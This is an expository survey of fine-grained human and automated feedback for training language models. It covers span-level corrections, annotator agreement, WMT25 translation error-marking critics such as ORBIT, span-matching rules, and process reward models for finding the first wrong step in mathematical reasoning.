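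| Training | False objects | Any false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| With corrections, plain DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| With corrections, weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |

The corrections account for all of the improvement on false statements about objects. For false statements of any kind, training on VQAv2 had already produced half the improvement. Giving corrected tokens extra weight made no difference for objects and a difference of three responses out of 146 overall, so the corrections contribute much more than the new formula.

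Yu and colleagues also replaced their data with 2,200 human rankings, and found that 200 corrected examples reduced hallucinations about as much as roughly ten times as many rankings did. Because the rankings came from another project, the two datasets differed in more than the format of the feedback.

Another of their tests is relevant to whether corrections are better than good examples. They fine-tuned their model on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model's descriptions were more detailed, but the share with a false statement rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to mention details it couldn't see. In Sharma and colleagues' text experiments, imitating a stronger model worked at least as well as feedback. A correction keeps most of what the model wrote, so it may be safer than an example that is beyond the model's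 abilities.

Users correct parts of a response whenever they edit a model's draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to learn from these edits. Developers can fine-tune the model to imitate the edited text, or use the edited text as the preferred response in a preference pair and the draft as the rejected one.

### People mark and the model rewrites

Marking parts of a response takes less effort than rewriting them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) has people mark the spans and a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, do the rewriting. The model answered difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators saw two of its responses at a time. They highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list (for example "it's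 too wordy" or "it misrepresents what the source actually says"), and chose the better response.

The same model then received its response with all the marks and reasons, and revised one disliked span at a time from left to right. Four disliked spans produced a chain of five versions, each counted as better than the one before. The 277 responses yielded 1,303 such edits. Because the model revised its own text, the gain can't come from a stronger writer, which was the objection raised against the recipes that used GPT-4 as a judge.

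Four people made 263 comparisons of the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which estimate quality from wins and losses, as in chess. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each model's difference from the best one.

| Training data | Elo | Difference from best |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
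| Fully revised responses, imitated | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and fully revised response | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – |

On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point gap between stepwise edits and ordinary preference pairs means the better model would win about 73% of comparisons, with an interval of 51% to 81%. An automated evaluator made 2,898 comparisons and found a larger gap of 253 points, with a much narrower interval (207 to 291). The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, even though the human evidence for it is thin.

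The number of pairs seems to matter little, because the model trained on 277 stepwise edits did about as well as the one trained on all of them. Training only on pairs of original and fully revised responses also worked about as well. Imitating the revised responses didn't help at all, even though they were the preferred responses in those pairs, so the model apparently learned from the contrast between the two versions.

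CH-Wang and colleagues found that plain DPO could make the model collapse when they used stepwise edits. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so training can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely. This risk is greater when the responses share most of their words. The researchers used a variant called APO-down for the edited pairs and plain DPO for the ordinary ones, so the loss function also differed between the models they compared.

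The larger gap in the evidence is that they never had the model revise its responses without human marks. A general instruction to improve the response might have produced part of the gain. They also didn't replace the annotators with a model, although they name this as a next step. Their result shows that marks and revisions beat preference pairs, but not that the marks had to come from people. Other researchers have automated such annotations, for example in RLAIF-V, a successor to RLHF-V.

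### The cost of marking

Marking spans adds little time when the annotator has to read the responses anyway. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two responses and 455 seconds, or 9% more, to choose and also mark spans in both, excluding unusually long and short times. The questions were deliberately hard, so reading took up much of the time, and the overhead could be larger for short or simple responses.

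In a study by Wu and colleagues, workers either compared four answers to a question or marked the faults in one answer and rewrote it. Either task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so the detailed feedback covered a quarter as many answers for the same money. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on such human-written answers to all the training questions, but it was less accurate than the one trained on marked faults.

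Checking the annotators' work adds to the cost. The largest of these collections, *HelpSteer3* by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), had more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries write feedback on 81,642 responses. A separate group then edited 14,461 responses to follow that feedback. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought was wrong instead. These edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the feedback lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect editors found it easier to delete text than to write it.

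They also left out responses that most annotators had called perfect or not helpful at all. A perfect response needs no correction, and a useless one needs a new answer. So corrections are most useful for partly right responses, while a verdict works for any response.

### When two people mark different parts

CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators mark the same 100 items to check consistency. The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47) but negligibly on exact spans and reasons. Exact agreement was also low on the 300 answers that two workers marked for Wu and colleagues, but with larger units the workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for factual accuracy, and 85% of answers for completeness.

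Some of this agreement is due to chance. Workers judged 75% of all answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.60. The workers could also see a human-written answer, and the researchers had selected the 15 best of about 70 applicants.

Annotators sometimes disagree only about where a fault begins and ends. In *MisSpans* by Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026), two language specialists compared fake news stories with the real ones and marked the false details. On 30 stories, their agreement (F1) was 0.703 when spans had to be identical and 0.846 when they only had to overlap. One specialist might mark a whole clause as invented where the other marked separate altered details within it, and Liu and colleagues think both choices are often defensible. *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations* (2019)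 found the same pattern in medical texts, and experts there agreed with each other more than crowd-workers did. A developer can deal with such disagreement by counting overlapping spans as agreement or by using larger units.

People may also mark different faults because nobody asked them to mark every one. CH-Wang and colleagues explain the low agreement among their annotators this way. They expect that annotators would often endorse each other's marks, but they didn't ask them to review those marks. They treat the variety as information about what different readers want.

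In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did run such a check, on a simpler task. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as legitimate if at least one annotator who had given it for that pair of sentences still accepted their own reason, even when others had chosen differently. Otherwise, it counted as an error. Annotators still accepted 89% of their own reasons, and their colleagues accepted 83% of all reasons. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.35 to 0.50 without the labels that annotators had taken back, and to 0.69 with only the labels that colleagues accepted. Both explanations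 were therefore partly right, since many disagreements came from mistakes but a good number remained after the review.

When readers disagree about factual errors in long answers, the main cause can be that some of them miss errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbot answers to medical questions section by section, and found little agreement (an alpha of 0.15). Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which the first readers had disagreed about or GPT-5 had judged differently from a reader. In 70% of the comparisons, the first reader had accepted a section in which the expert found an error, and the reverse happened in less than 3%. Nearly all these sections were already in dispute, so readers miss errors less often than this in general. The experts' verdicts weren't definitive either.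 Two experts reviewing the same section gave the same verdict 81% of the time, but they found errors in almost every section, so this was barely better than chance (an alpha of 0.05).

Judgements of preference leave more room for legitimate differences. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Wu and colleagues' relevance marks seem to be judgements of this kind. They looked at 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model contradicted the worker, and all 20 contained background information that some readers would want and others wouldn't. A reader who likes background information isn't wrong to leave it unmarked, whereas missing a false date is an error however many readers do it.

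The harm from a missed fault depends on how training uses the marks. In the method of Wu and colleagues, an unmarked sentence becomes an example of an error-free sentence, so the reward model learns to reward the fault. When the feedback consists of an original and a corrected version, a missed fault usually remains in both, so the comparison pushes the model only weakly toward or away from the fault. A false alarm is harmful in both cases because it teaches the model to avoid something correct.

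## Marking the faulty words

Translation is the best test of whether automated critics can mark the faulty parts of a text, because critics can always check a translation against its source, and people and machines have scored, marked and corrected translations from the same collections. In the 2025 WMT25 contest, people marked the faulty words far better than automated critics did. In October 2026, one team reported a critic that matched experts' marks better than another expert did, while a second team reported critics that still did worse than people. The teams used different models, prompts and rules for what counts as a match, and their reference marks came from people with very different skills.

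### How annotators mark a translation

Most annotators follow one of two schemes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they select each error, assign it a category such as mistranslation, omission or punctuation, and rate it as major or minor. The scoring formula usually subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a translation with one major and three minor errors scores −8.

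In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators still mark error spans and their severities but not their categories, and then set the overall score themselves on a slider from 0 to 100. The WMT25 annotators used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

The contest compares spans character by character. Suppose a person marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors in "I don't speak Spanish!", which makes 8 characters. A critic marks "speak Spanish", also as a major error, which makes 13 characters including the space. The two sets of marks share the 7 characters of "Spanish", so

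$$P=\tfrac{7}{13}=0.54,\qquad R=\tfrac{7}{8}=0.88,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times 7}{13+8}=0.67$$

If the critic had labeled the error minor, each shared character would get half credit, and F1 would fall to 0.33. The critic missed one of the two faults entirely, but this barely affects its recall because that fault, "I", is a single character.

### Scores, spans and corrections at WMT25

In the scoring task, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automated scorers with human scores. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking whole translation systems, with 0.849 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Results were much weaker for single passages, where the measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same passage that the scorer puts in the same order as the human scores, counting ties. YiSi-1, which compares the words of a translation with those of a human translation, had the top result, 0.558. GPT-4.1 reached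 0.489 and Claude 4 only 0.352.

The organisers had also entered a scorer that they deliberately handicapped by giving it the translation but not the source text. It reached 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1. A scorer can be this unreliable on single passages and still rank systems well, because averaging over hundreds of passages cancels out many of its errors. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the older word-matching programs did, and suggest that longer, harder passages and a wider range of languages may have contributed.

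The scoring task has a human baseline only for catastrophic translations, those the first annotator scored below 10 out of 100. The second annotator identified them with an F1 of 98% for Egyptian Arabic, 86% for Serbian and 78% for Bhojpuri, while the best scorers reached 84%, 74% and 67%. Many of these translations were in the wrong dialect, script or language. For Icelandic and Russian, where this was not a major problem, the best scorers did slightly better than the second annotator.

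Three teams entered the span task, all using language models. Their main entries averaged F1 scores of 9.1%, 11.6% and 13.5%, against 47.5% for the second human annotator. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, quote this result as 9–13% for the best systems and 47% for people. The figures are right, but 9% is the score of the weakest main entry. The human average also leaves out two language pairs that had only one set of annotations. On the other 14, the best entry averages 13.0%.

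The 47.5% figure overstates how consistent people usually are. For Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, annotators often marked a whole passage as wrong, and two people who both do this agree almost perfectly. Human F1 for Maasai was 93%. Without these four languages, the second annotator averages 27% and the best entry 11%. For translations into Japanese and Chinese, the second annotator reached only 12%, and the best entry reached 10% and 9% respectively. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) add in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that the two sets of ESA marks were not guaranteed to come from different people. If one person sometimes made both, the human figure is too high. People were still clearly ahead, but by a smaller margin than in the headline numbers.

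In the correction task, systems received 6,000 translations in six language pairs, along with the error spans and quality score an automated critic had given each one. Three teams submitted six systems. The organisers measured how much the corrections changed each translation's score from COMETKiwi, an automated scorer. They did not have people correct the same translations for comparison. The winning system raised the score by 0.020 on average, the runner-up raised it by 0.003, and the other four lowered it.

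The winning system used the quality score to choose one of six language models, which then translated the passage again rather than making local repairs. The same team also tried a system that replaced each word marked as faulty with a blank and had a model fill it in. That system came last, at −0.011. Another team's system, which was told to correct only the errors, lowered the score by 0.006.

These results are weak evidence about correction, because COMETKiwi is poor at scoring single passages. In the scoring task it did slightly worse than the scorer that had no access to the source. Two other measures, which compare the corrected translation with a human one, give conflicting results on whether the winner's changes helped. Many of the original translations were also already good, which left little to improve. The largest gains were in Icelandic.

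### Where models and people disagree

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple tested general-purpose models on a much larger scale. They used the WMT25 data, an MQM collection from WMT23, and their own MQM collection covering 70 language pairs. Their models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, none of them among the strongest available when the paper appeared. They switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, set it to low for GPT-OSS and left Gemini on its default setting. They adapted the models' instructions from those for human annotators and left out worked examples, which had not improved agreement.

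The table below shows the F1 scores on the WMT23 collection, where three people marked each translation. In the first row, two spans match if they share at least one character.

| | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
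| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

Three of the four models scored within 0.04 of people on major errors, and GPT-OSS matched people on mistranslations. Most of the gap between models and people comes from minor errors, especially punctuation, and from omissions, where there are no wrong words to mark. Rare categories such as currency formats were difficult for both models and people. Minor errors matter more as translation systems improve, because they are often the only difference between two good translations.

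The results on the 70 language pairs were similar. When any overlap counted as a match, people agreed with each other at 0.36, and the models agreed with people at 0.23–0.33. On major errors, Gemini agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other (0.24 against 0.20). On the WMT25 data the gap was wider, at 0.45 against about 0.30.

Models also failed to catch translations in the wrong variety of a language. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators followed their instructions to mark each of these in full and score it 0, but the models gave them high scores, presumably because the meaning was right.

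The researchers asked each model to quote every faulty span and give the positions of its first and last characters, but for every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted words. Language models process text as tokens, so they are probably bad at counting characters. The researchers ignored the positions and searched the translation for the quoted words, taking the first match.

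A developer who relies on the character positions a model gives will mark mostly the wrong text, even when the model has found the right fault. Having the model quote the faulty words works unless those words occur more than once in the passage. Two of the WMT25 teams found ways around this problem. One trained its model to lengthen a quotation until it was unique in the passage, and the other had its models insert numbered tags around the faulty words.

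### A critic that matches experts

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) report much better results for ORBIT, a set of critics they developed at the technology company Yandex. Three professional linguists independently marked 600 English–Russian translations. Two linguists' marks served as references, and the third linguist's marks scored an average F1 of 45.5 out of 100 against them. The multi-call version of ORBIT, which combines several models, scored 52.1 against the same references.

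They built the critic in stages, so it is possible to see roughly how much each change contributed.

| Critic | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM, an established prompt with its own examples | GPT-5.2 | 27.0 |
| Detailed instructions with a short example of each kind of error | GPT-5.2 | 39.3 |
| The same with two fully marked translations | GPT-5.2 | 44.8 |
| Brief instructions with two fully marked translations | GPT-5.2 | 45.7 |
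| The same, with a newer model | GPT-5.4 | 48.7 |
| Reports from three models, merged | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.1 |
| *A third expert* | – | *45.5* |

Better instructions and examples account for most of the improvement. GPT-5.4 reached only 31.3 with the established prompt, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 48.5 with ORBIT's prompt, almost as much as GPT-5.4 did with that same prompt.

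Whether the examples helped depended on their quality. Several linguists had marked ORBIT's examples together and settled their disagreements, and the researchers chose two that between them covered most categories and severities. When they used examples based on ordinary WMT25 annotations instead, F1 averaged 37.0, lower than with no marked translations. This may explain why Almaghout and colleagues gained nothing from adding examples.

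However, a good prompt isn't enough for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 24.6 with the same prompt because it reported more than twice as many errors as an expert. Qwen-235B scored 39.2. The four models in the Apple study included close relatives of both, so the choice of models probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

In the last stage, the three models mark the translation separately, and Claude Opus 4.6 merges their reports. The models may describe one error with different boundaries, categories and severities, so a simple vote would not work. The individual models had recall between 45.0 and 51.5, and merging raised it to 60.3 while precision stayed at 45.8. Merging three runs of one model gave an F1 of 50.8, so most of the benefit doesn't require different models. Adding two weaker models to the three reduced F1 to 50.3, because they produced too many false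 alarms. When GPT-5.4 merged the reports, F1 was only 48.0, lower than GPT-5.4's own score as a critic.

ORBIT's multi-call version also found 82% of the errors that experts rated as major, compared with 65% for another expert. It costs about $1,720 per 10,000 translations, and a single pass by a professional costs about $48,920.

Experts did better than the critic at one task, identifying the better of two translations. The researchers used the marks to calculate an MQM score for both translations of each of the 300 source passages, and checked which translation scored better. A third expert's marks gave the right order in 75.3% of pairs and the critic's in 69.3%, a difference of 18 pairs.

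The critic can find more faults and still rank translations less accurately because the ranking depends heavily on severity. Suppose translation A has one major error and translation B has three minor ones. Their scores are −5 and −3, so B is better. A critic that marks the exact span of all four errors but calls the major one minor gives A −1 and B −3, and wrongly prefers A. By contrast, the critic described earlier misses half the faults but still usually picks the better response.

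Automated critics don't generally have this weakness. When the multi-call critic rated accuracy and fluency directly instead of through the error count, it ranked translations about as well as experts on accuracy (67.7% against 67.3%) and somewhat better on fluency (73.7% against 70.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own nearly matched the experts on ranking, with 74.7% of pairs ranked correctly by MQM score, and did slightly better than them on spans, with an F1 of 47.9.

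### What counts as a match

The comparison between ORBIT and the experts also depends on the matching rule. Popov and colleagues count two spans as a full match if they share even one character, and allow each span only one partner. Perrella and colleagues compare this rule with two others, exact match and partial credit. Exact match requires identical boundaries. Partial credit also pairs the spans, but a pair's precision is the share of the critic's span that overlaps the person's, and its recall is the share of the person's span that overlaps the critic's. It averages these over all spans, so a long error counts no more than a short one.

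The table applies these rules and the contest's character count to "I don't speak Spanish!", again assuming that the person marked "I" and "Spanish" and that the severities agree.

| The critic marks | Exact match | Character count | Any overlap | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Spanish" | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "speak Spanish" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
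| The whole sentence | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Under the any-overlap rule, a critic that marks the whole sentence scores as well as one that marks only the word "Spanish". Counting characters gives about four times as much credit for finding "Spanish" as for finding "I", although each is a single error.

Perrella and colleagues showed that critics could exploit the any-overlap rule. They took the spans that four language models had marked and lengthened them at both ends, which made them less precise. Scores rose under that rule and fell under the other two.

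The researchers found a similar problem with calculating F1 for each translation and taking the mean. Depending on the test set, between 19% and 77% of translations contained no marked errors, and for these a critic scores 1 if it reports nothing and 0 if it reports anything. When the researchers deleted some of the models' marks at random, the mean went up. Pooling all the spans before calculating F1 avoids the problem, and both the main WMT25 result and the ORBIT results are based on pooled spans. The researchers recommend combining pooling with partial credit.

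ORBIT's advantage shrinks or disappears under other scoring rules. With partial credit, the third expert loses about 5 points of recall and 6 of precision, which puts expert F1 at about 40. The three single-model versions lose about 2 points of recall but 14 to 20 of precision, and all three fall below the experts. Their precision probably drops because models mark longer stretches of text around an error. The multi-call version loses precision in the same way.

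Popov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 decide which marks described the same error, even if their boundaries differed. On this measure the experts scored 53.1 and the multi-call version 56.4, though GPT-5.4 may favour marks like its own. Models are therefore about as good as experts at noticing errors in these translations, but worse at marking exactly where the errors begin and end. A person reading the marks will hardly notice an extra word or two, but a developer who lowers the reward on every marked token will penalize those extra words as errors.

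Perrella and colleagues used the partial-credit rule to compare human annotators with models from 2025 that were given no worked examples. On English–German translations from 2023, two annotators scored 36.7 and 38.2 against a third, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 32.4. On Chinese–English, the annotators scored 39.8 and 42.1, and the same model scored 40.0. The gap was modest for English–German and absent for Chinese–English, even under a stricter rule and without ORBIT's examples.

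Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the scoring rules seem the same. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple and Popov and colleagues at Yandex both used the WMT23 annotations and counted any overlap between spans as a match. Human F1 averaged 0.51 over two language pairs in the Apple paper, but was 0.36 and 0.43 for the same pairs in the Yandex paper. The difference is probably because the Yandex paper used a smaller sample and let each span match only one other.

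### Who made the reference marks

The skill of the reference annotators may matter even more than the matching rule. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) introduced RATE, the annotation scheme that ORBIT uses. RATE has fewer categories than MQM, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. Thirteen professional translators applied it to English–Russian translations from the 2024 WMT contest. A larger group of in-house annotators, who spoke good English but didn't need translation experience, marked the same texts under ESA.

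| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house annotators, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The first two groups followed nearly the same procedure, yet the in-house annotators marked five times as many errors, so the procedure can't account for most of the difference. The in-house annotators also had to meet stricter requirements and took more than four times as long.

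When the reference annotators miss most of the errors, a good critic gets a bad score. If a critic reports the 4.66 errors per passage that a professional would, but a WMT annotator marked 0.65, the critic's precision is at most $0.65/4.66$, or 14%. Its F1 is then 0.24 even if it finds every error the annotator marked, because its other four marks per passage count as false alarms. In the ORBIT data, where the experts' marks were the reference, the WMT annotators had an F1 of 0.206, with 62% precision and 12% recall. The experts agreed with most of the errors the annotators marked, but the annotators missed most of the errors the experts found.

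The same thing happened when the ORBIT researchers moved to other languages without changing the critic's examples. The human column compares a second annotator with the first.

| Language pair | Scheme | Second annotator | ORBIT, multi-call |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | MQM | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| Chinese–English | MQM | 42.9 | 49.9 |
| Czech–German | ESA | 27.2 | 30.4 |
| English–Italian | ESA | 22.6 | 18.2 |
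| English–Chinese | ESA | 16.7 | 16.1 |

In Italian, the critic found 70% of the first annotator's errors, while the second annotator found 26%. But only about one in ten of the critic's marks matched the first annotator's, so its F1 was lower than the second annotator's. Some of the rest were surely false alarms, and others were errors that the first annotator had overlooked. Both lower the score equally, and only someone who reviews the critic's extra marks can tell them apart.

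The WMT25 result of 13.5% against 47.5% has the same weakness. ESA annotators made the reference marks for most language pairs, and two people who both mark only the most obvious errors can agree with each other more than either agrees with a thorough critic. Low precision against such marks is therefore weak evidence of how many of a critic's reports are wrong. This is one reason some projects now have annotators revise a machine's marks instead of starting from scratch.

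Experts are also an imperfect reference because they disagree with each other. In the ORBIT data, one expert matched only 47% of another's marks. The critic's F1 of 52.1 therefore means that it agrees with individual experts slightly more than they agree with each other, not that half its reports are wrong or that it finds everything an expert would.

### Cultural and factual errors

Outside translation, critics often have no source text to check a response against. A fluent, accurate response can still get a custom, a form of address or a local assumption wrong, and a critic needs to know the culture to notice. *JuICE* (2026) tests critics on cultural errors. The best critic had a recall of 0.48 on faults that people had found, so it missed more than half of them.

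A recall of 0.48 may be no worse than human level, since the translation experts recalled only 47% of each other's marks. Still, a developer can't rely on the critic alone to remove these faults from a model's outputs. The models' failure to object to Modern Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic looks like a related problem. The text made sense and kept the meaning, but it was in the wrong variety of Arabic for its readers.

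Automated scorers have cultural biases too. One of the additional WMT25 test sets used source texts that didn't specify a worker's gender, and paired translations that differed only in whether the worker was grammatically masculine or feminine. An unbiased scorer would rate both versions about equally. Lavie and colleagues report that every scorer analysed showed a significant difference between them, and most preferred the masculine version. For jobs such as nursing and cleaning, the preference often reversed.

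Factual errors in prose vary more, because only some can be checked against a document. People agree well on those. The two specialists who compared fake news stories with the originals reached an F1 of 0.85 when overlapping spans counted as a match, far above the 0.51 for translation errors. An automated critic would therefore have to be much more accurate to match people on these errors than on translation errors. Mistranslations are the closest equivalent in translation because they also conflict with a given text, and they are among the errors that models mark about as well as people do.

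Readers overlook many factual errors when they have no document to compare the output with, as the medical experts' review of chatbot answers showed. An automated critic may be right about an error that no reader marked, so its apparent false alarms need checking against evidence. Checking them against the readers' marks would repeat the problem with the WMT annotators.

Another WMT25 test set contains translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Several widely used scorers often rated these translations highly. This fault is easy to miss in any long text because every sentence can look fine on its own, so the critic has to keep comparing the whole output with what the writer was supposed to say.

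## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

One wrong step in a model's reasoning can spoil everything after it. Suppose step 3 of a solution gives a triangle an area of 12 when the area is 14, and step 4 correctly doubles 12. Whether step 4 counts as correct is debatable, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks critics to find only the first wrong step. By early 2025, the best critic tested already performed close to human level at this task on school and competition mathematics. Critics have done worse on full proofs, and much worse on the long transcripts of AI agents.

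### Step labels and process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Developers train it on step labels, here simplified to $y_i=1$ for a correct step and $y_i=0$ for a wrong one. If $r_i$ is the model's predicted probability that step $i$ is correct, and the solution has $K$ steps, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

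A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Developers find the first error by taking the first step whose score falls below a threshold. They usually rank whole solutions by multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest. For step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.15 and the lowest score is 0.2.

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It contains 800,000 step labels on a model's solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. OpenAI's researchers found that models trained with feedback on steps solved these problems significantly better than models trained with feedback on final answers. The difference is smaller on simpler problems, where *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reports that reward models trained only on final answers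 came close to reproducing feedback on steps.

The likely reason is that in an easy problem a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which has Olympiad-level problems. On hard problems, therefore, a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is correct.

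### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive because the annotators have to understand the mathematics. Researchers from Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions describe an automatic substitute in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). They cut a solution off after step $s_i$, have a model finish it $N$ times, and count how often it reaches the known right answer $a^*$. If the continuations end in answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the Monte Carlo estimate of the step's quality is

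$$\hat q(s_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*)$$

This share is the "soft" label. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers sampled eight continuations per step and trained their reward model on the hard labels.

The estimate measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is right. Suppose seven people buy €12 tickets at a 25% discount, for a total of €63. A solution begins, "Seven tickets cost €74 before the discount," when the correct figure is €84. Six of eight continuations redo the multiplication and reach €63, and the other two take 25% off €74 and get €55.50. The false statement therefore gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1.

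A correct step can also score badly. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13, and the first step correctly notes that $7^{12}$ leaves a remainder of 1. Since $100=8\times12+4$, the solver only has to divide $7^4=2401$ by 13, which leaves 9. If a weak sampler reaches this answer in only 5% of its attempts, there is a $0.95^8$, or 66%, chance that all eight continuations fail and the correct step gets a hard label of "wrong".

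Sampling more continuations would let more such steps pass the hard test, but more wrong steps would pass too. A wrong step from which 10% of continuations reach the right answer passes 57% of the time with eight continuations and 81% with 16.

These noisy labels were still useful for training. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on them raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a reward model trained on final answers raised it to 31.3%.

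### People, continuations and a model judge compared

ProcessBench directly tests whether a critic can locate errors. For each of 3,400 solutions written by twelve models, the critic must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score, which differs from the F1 used for marked spans, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that never reports an error scores 0.

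Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labeled the solutions. They hesitated so much over the harder problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts, out of at most five, had to agree on each label, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because too few agreed.

Human performance can be roughly estimated from the published agreement rates. After the most disputed solutions were removed, the average annotator matched the final label for 83–90% of faulty solutions and 94–99% of correct ones, depending on the problem set, which gives an average F1 of about 91. This overstates human performance because of that removal and because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 without the reference solutions.

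Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used ProcessBench to compare sources of training labels. They fine-tuned reward models on human labels from PRM800K, two sets of Monte Carlo labels, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's judgments of each step. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy on seven sets of problems when the reward model chose one of eight answers to each problem.

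| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels produced the best critic from the least data. They covered only MATH problems, but their advantage also held on the Olympiad problems. The second and third rows give the most direct comparison because they use the same solutions. In that comparison, the Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems and much worse on Olympiad problems, where a sampler is more likely to fail after a correct step.

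The comparison is less favourable to people than it looks because the model judge was mediocre. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when asked to find errors directly, far below o1-mini. The experiment shows that human labels were better than those of an ordinary 2024 model, but not how they would compare with labels from a strong reasoning model.

The order is quite different in the last column, where none of the four reward models did better than a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. This test gives full credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, so a critic that is good at spotting faulty steps may lose a point by rejecting such an answer. Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the first error in 3.8% of them, and the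 one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

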